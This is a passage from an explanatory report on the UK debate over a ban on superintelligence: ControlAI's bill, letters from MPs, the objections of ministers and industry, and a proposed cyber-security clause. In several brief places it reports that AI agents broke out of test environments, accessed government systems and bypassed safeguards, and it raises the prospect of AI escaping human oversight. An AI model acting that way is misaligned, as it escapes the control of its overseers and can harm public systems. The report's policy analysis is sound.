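On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher argue for a new law in a short speech in the Commons. Unlike an amendment, the bill could contain the whole prohibition. Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to back the bill. They also asked him to use the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to build a "coalition of the willing" for an international agreement. Stan reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government had already declined to support the bill, though Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was open to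 narrower measures on national security.

The letter is the best measure so far of parliamentary support for a ban. Its 70-odd signatories did not necessarily all sign the earlier, milder statement, which had 93 Westminster signatories, so the totals don't show that three-quarters of those 93 went further. Stan names five signatories of the letter besides Sobel, and four of them are also on ControlAI's list: Butler, Goldsmith, the Labour MP John McDonnell and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. The fifth, the broadcaster and peer Floella Benjamin, is not.

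The five well-known names suggest that the letter drew mostly on existing supporters and added some new ones, though five is too few for a reliable estimate. Even if everyone who signed the letter was among the 93 original signatories, more than a dozen of the 93 did not sign it. Some may have objected to a ban, and others may not have replied in time.

In either case, a large part of the coalition was willing to endorse a specific and much more demanding policy. This is a better result for ControlAI than the statement alone, since nobody could mistake the letter for a reminder about Labour's manifesto. But the signatories were still a small minority of Parliament, and the peers among them could not help the bill pass the Commons.

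### The second reading

The bill's second reading, when MPs debate its principles for the first time, was set for Friday 13 November. MPs debate backbench bills on only a few Fridays a year, and bills from MPs who have won places in a ballot take priority over those introduced under the Ten Minute Rule. If time runs out, a single MP can block a bill by objecting.

MPs probably did not debate Sobel's bill that day. Six days later, on 19 November, Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had co-sponsored the kill switch amendment, was due to lead a debate on advanced AI. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described it as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, which would rule out an earlier debate on the bill there. That description may not be accurate, because *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026)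 had announced another debate with Lake for 26 October, though that one may have taken place outside the main chamber or been postponed.

Lake got time for a debate from the Backbench Business Committee, which gives some Commons time to subjects that backbenchers choose. He planned to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems and limits on the development of superintelligence. Such a debate lasts much longer than a ten-minute speech and lets other MPs take part, but it cannot change the law.

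Select committees can also press ministers, and can question the prime minister in person. On 30 November the Labour MP Liam Byrne, whose committee had published a report on AI safety two weeks before, asked Burnham about companies using AI to improve AI without human involvement. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham called for "the start of a new conversation about AI" and promised to publish a letter he had just received from AISI. Byrne is not on ControlAI's list of supporters, and nothing in the exchange links his questions to its campaign.

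## Persuading ministers: the objections of government and industry, and the replies

MPs and peers could make ministers explain why there was no law, but the explanation kept changing. In December 2025 DSIT said that existing rules already covered AI. In autumn 2026 Narayan said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. In December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said that a national law could leave the country worse off.

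### "AI is already regulated"

After more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, a DSIT spokesperson responded that "AI is already regulated in the UK", according to the Christian charity CARE's *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation*. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) lists existing rules on data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety. These mostly apply to whoever uses an AI system. For example, an employer that relies on a model to sack people unfairly can already lose at a tribunal. No law requires a developer to show AISI a new model.

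Even the law on using AI has gaps. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes it as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody coordinating them. The committee also found that big developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, and that these users are often less able to spot the danger.

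Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (August 2026) that Labour's original promise had been based on abilities AI might one day have, and that AI now had them. Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of new security flaws, and the Chancellor had told banks to prepare for a major security event.

By then the government was softening its position. Narayan said in August that he would consider compulsory testing before deployment if existing mechanisms failed, according to UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?*. In September a government spokesperson told the press that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". In a letter to Byrne that month, Narayan (2026) wrote that he was keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not say what would make him choose one.

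### Growth and investment

Miotti said that AI companies were lobbying the British and American governments to stall regulation, arguing that it was premature and would crush innovation. He added that some of these companies also "say AIs could destroy humanity".

The companies' first point had some independent support. In September 2024 the Tony Blair Institute warned that experts disagreed about which risks were most pressing, how to evaluate future systems, and therefore what the law should require. This disagreement is a good reason to avoid detailed safety rules, but a weaker reason to avoid compulsory testing, because testing is how the government would find out what else to require.

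The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee answered the objection about growth by arguing that Britain would get the full benefit of AI only if people trusted it. Drawing on OECD estimates, the committee said AI could add up to £38 billion a year to output and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It said recent incidents had damaged public trust, with AI agents breaking out of test environments, accessing government systems and bypassing safeguards.

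The committee's summary gives little evidence for this link, and people often use technology they distrust. But the estimated gains come from using AI across the whole economy, and a testing law for a few developers would barely affect most of that use unless those developers kept their models out of Britain. The growth objection is more serious for ControlAI's draft bill, under which a researcher in London could go to prison for work that is legal in California.

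### Acting without the United States

In 2025, anonymous sources said ministers feared upsetting the Trump administration. Reynolds made a related argument publicly on 6 December 2026, when he told the BBC that much of the AI race was about competition between the United States and China, and that no single country could pass a law to regulate frontier AI on its own. He said that proposing rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reported the interview.

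Reynolds was right about where the companies are. The business committee also says that American and Chinese firms, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. But by late 2026, matching US policy might no longer mean doing nothing. In September OpenAI said that "several serious frontier safety proposals" were taking shape in Congress and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. If Congress passed a law, Britain would need its own to match.

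### "Currently illegal" to train a frontier model

At Labour's conference in autumn 2026, Narayan made the new argument that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model". He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

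Breese reported that John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train on material that it owns or has licensed. If it copies other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing said the British courts had come closest to testing the point in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK.

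Copyright law is in any case a poor substitute for a safety law. It restricts what a developer may copy, not what the finished model can do, so a company that can afford to license its data could lawfully train a very dangerous model. Britain does have a shortage of data centres, but Labour came to power promising to remove planning obstacles to building them. If the shortage is protecting the country, the government's growth policy is weakening that protection.

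Narayan's point also weakens the argument about growth. If nobody can train a frontier model in Britain, the country would lose little business by banning the most dangerous kind.

### Losing access to the newest models

Reynolds's main objection was practical. He told the BBC that "the challenge" would be if Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". Constantin cites a Financial Times report that Reynolds also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, as counter-productive. Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

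The Guardian reported that officials also worried AISI could lose its early access to American models if the UK created a new regulator. That access is valuable. AISI had recently found that two OpenAI models could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an article critical of the government's own plans, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no frontier AI law that could explain the UK's figure, and the EU's figure was only four percentage points higher even though it has a dedicated AI law. These figures suggest that regulation may delay some models, but they do not suggest that it cuts a country off from them. Britain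 might still fare worse than the EU under similar rules, because its market is smaller and companies would lose less by staying away.

Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This answers the claim that there would be no one to regulate, since an American company with British customers has business to lose there. But terms of sale wouldn't cover a model that a company uses only internally in California, and such a model could still attack British networks if it escaped.

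If the officials are right, AISI would have early access only as long as Britain did not regulate the companies that provide it. That would be a weakness in the voluntary system, because it would give those companies considerable power over what Parliament can do.

### Harms that already exist

Other critics want a different law. Breese describes legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harm, such as damage to mental health. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concentrated on present harm. Its report of 14 September 2026 covers sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, and facial recognition in public places. The committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

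None of this is an argument against regulating frontier developers. The committee's chair, Sobel, had introduced ControlAI's bill six days before the report came out. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, also supports both ControlAI's campaign and a watchdog for AI in the public sector. The risks he lists range from children's mental health to whether advanced AI will serve humanity's interests.

The two causes do compete for parliamentary time. A single bill covering both could end up like Kyle's comprehensive one. Two separate bills would avoid that problem, but ministers would have to find time for both.

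### What companies said

Several technology firms accepted a law limited to frontier AI from the start. After the King's Speech of July 2024, Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, told the news site BusinessCloud that tighter rules for frontier systems were "sensible". He wanted ministers to leave alone narrow AI, such as tools that spot bank fraud or read patients' scans. Amanda Brock of OpenUK, which promotes open technology, welcomed the plan to regulate only the largest models. She feared a repeat of the EU's AI Act, which she thought might be too burdensome for all but the biggest companies to comply with. Leigh Bates of PwC pointed out that even a law aimed at a few developers could affect the many firms that build on their models.

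OpenAI went further. UKTN's *OpenAI ‘in favour’ of UK AI legislation, policy chief says* (2024) reported that Brittany Smith, the company's head of UK policy, said at Labour's conference that September that it was "in favour of legislation". Two years later Business Quarter reported that OpenAI backed binding British requirements for the few organisations developing the most capable models. That position is close to the wording of Labour's manifesto, but it is not support for ControlAI's bill, which would ban some of the research that frontier companies do. It is also easy for a company to favour a law before its details have been written.

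The position of the other large developers is less clear. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind gave evidence to MPs on 13 October 2026, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Tom Lue, a vice-president of Google DeepMind, has said that an unrestrained race "to the bottom" would be terrible for society, but he was discussing the pace of AI development, not a British bill. Burnham told MPs that he had spoken directly to the leading labs, including Anthropic, and had gathered from some in the industry that "intervention is needed". His account is second-hand, and "intervention" could mean an international agreement.

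The trade body techUK analysed the May 2026 King's Speech bill by bill in *The King's Speech* (2026) and welcomed the government's focus on "pro-growth regulation". It did not complain that a frontier AI bill was missing.

### The meetings with ministers

Industry had far more chances than ControlAI to make its case in person. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings on AI with companies or pro-AI bodies, and about one with ControlAI. At DSIT, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to one.

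The first comparison exaggerates the imbalance because it sets a whole industry against one non-profit, which was mostly lobbying backbenchers and peers at the time. The DSIT ratio is fairer, since it counts everyone else who got a meeting. Neither figure proves that the companies changed ministers' minds. Ministers wanted investment and data centres and had to talk to the firms that could provide them, so a meeting about AI need not have been about regulation. Labour had put growth first in its manifesto before most of these meetings. At least one of the companies, OpenAI, was also publicly asking for a law. Showing influence would require records of what the companies asked for and evidence that policy then changed.

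### What the government offered instead

On 12 October 2026 ministers announced that they would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to protect essential services from AI, including systems that escape human oversight. "We will legislate wherever necessary", Narayan said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Ministers proposed a new clause a week later, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

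Smith reports that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run tests and penalise those that refuse. These powers could reach a developer if an energy company or data centre used its model, because the government could then treat the developer as a critical supplier. Smith objects that Parliament would probably have only one day to examine such broad powers. Much of the detail would also come later, in regulations that MPs can normally accept or reject but not amend.

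On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AISI had warned him, with much uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outpace people's capacity "to oversee and control them". There had been more reports of AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and hoped to turn this into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

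The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and AI that serves the public good. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them evaluations by AISI, but did not announce any duty to accept these evaluations. When Byrne told him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its safety work, Burnham replied by describing his talks with the labs, according to Byrne's transcript.

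The business committee had published a much fuller list of what was missing on 18 November.

| Gap identified by the committee | October clause, as reported | Burnham's guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Nothing reported | None |
| Legal power to access models | Yes, where essential services use them | Voluntary evaluation by AISI |
| Independent checks on safety claims | Government could test systems | Yes, in principle |
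| Controls on training and internal use | Possibly, through inspections | General principle of human control |
| Safety evidence before release | Government could order tests | Nothing specific |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Under consideration | Prompt reporting, in principle |
| Power to stop a release | Penalties, but no reported power to halt | Ability to step in, with no legal power |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Could cover open-weight models already in use | Keep AI from bad actors |
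| Liability and redress | Nothing reported | None |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Nothing reported | None |

The clause does more than Burnham's guardrails to fill these gaps, because it would create legal powers, whereas any G20 agreement would depend on governments choosing to keep it. But the clause appears to apply only once an essential service uses a model. A company could train a dangerous system and run it internally without being covered, much as it could have under Sobel's kill switch amendment. The committee wanted controls at that earlier stage and a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

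The clause is also hard to reconcile with Reynolds's position seven weeks later, when he opposed making independent testing a legal duty although his government had asked Parliament for the power to test AI systems. Ministers might resolve this by testing only models that hospitals or power companies depend on, or only after something has gone wrong. The business committee accepted that the government, answerable to Parliament, must decide which risks are acceptable. Under the clause as Smith describes it, ministers would also decide which companies to inspect and penalise, while worrying that the same companies might withhold their models from Britain.
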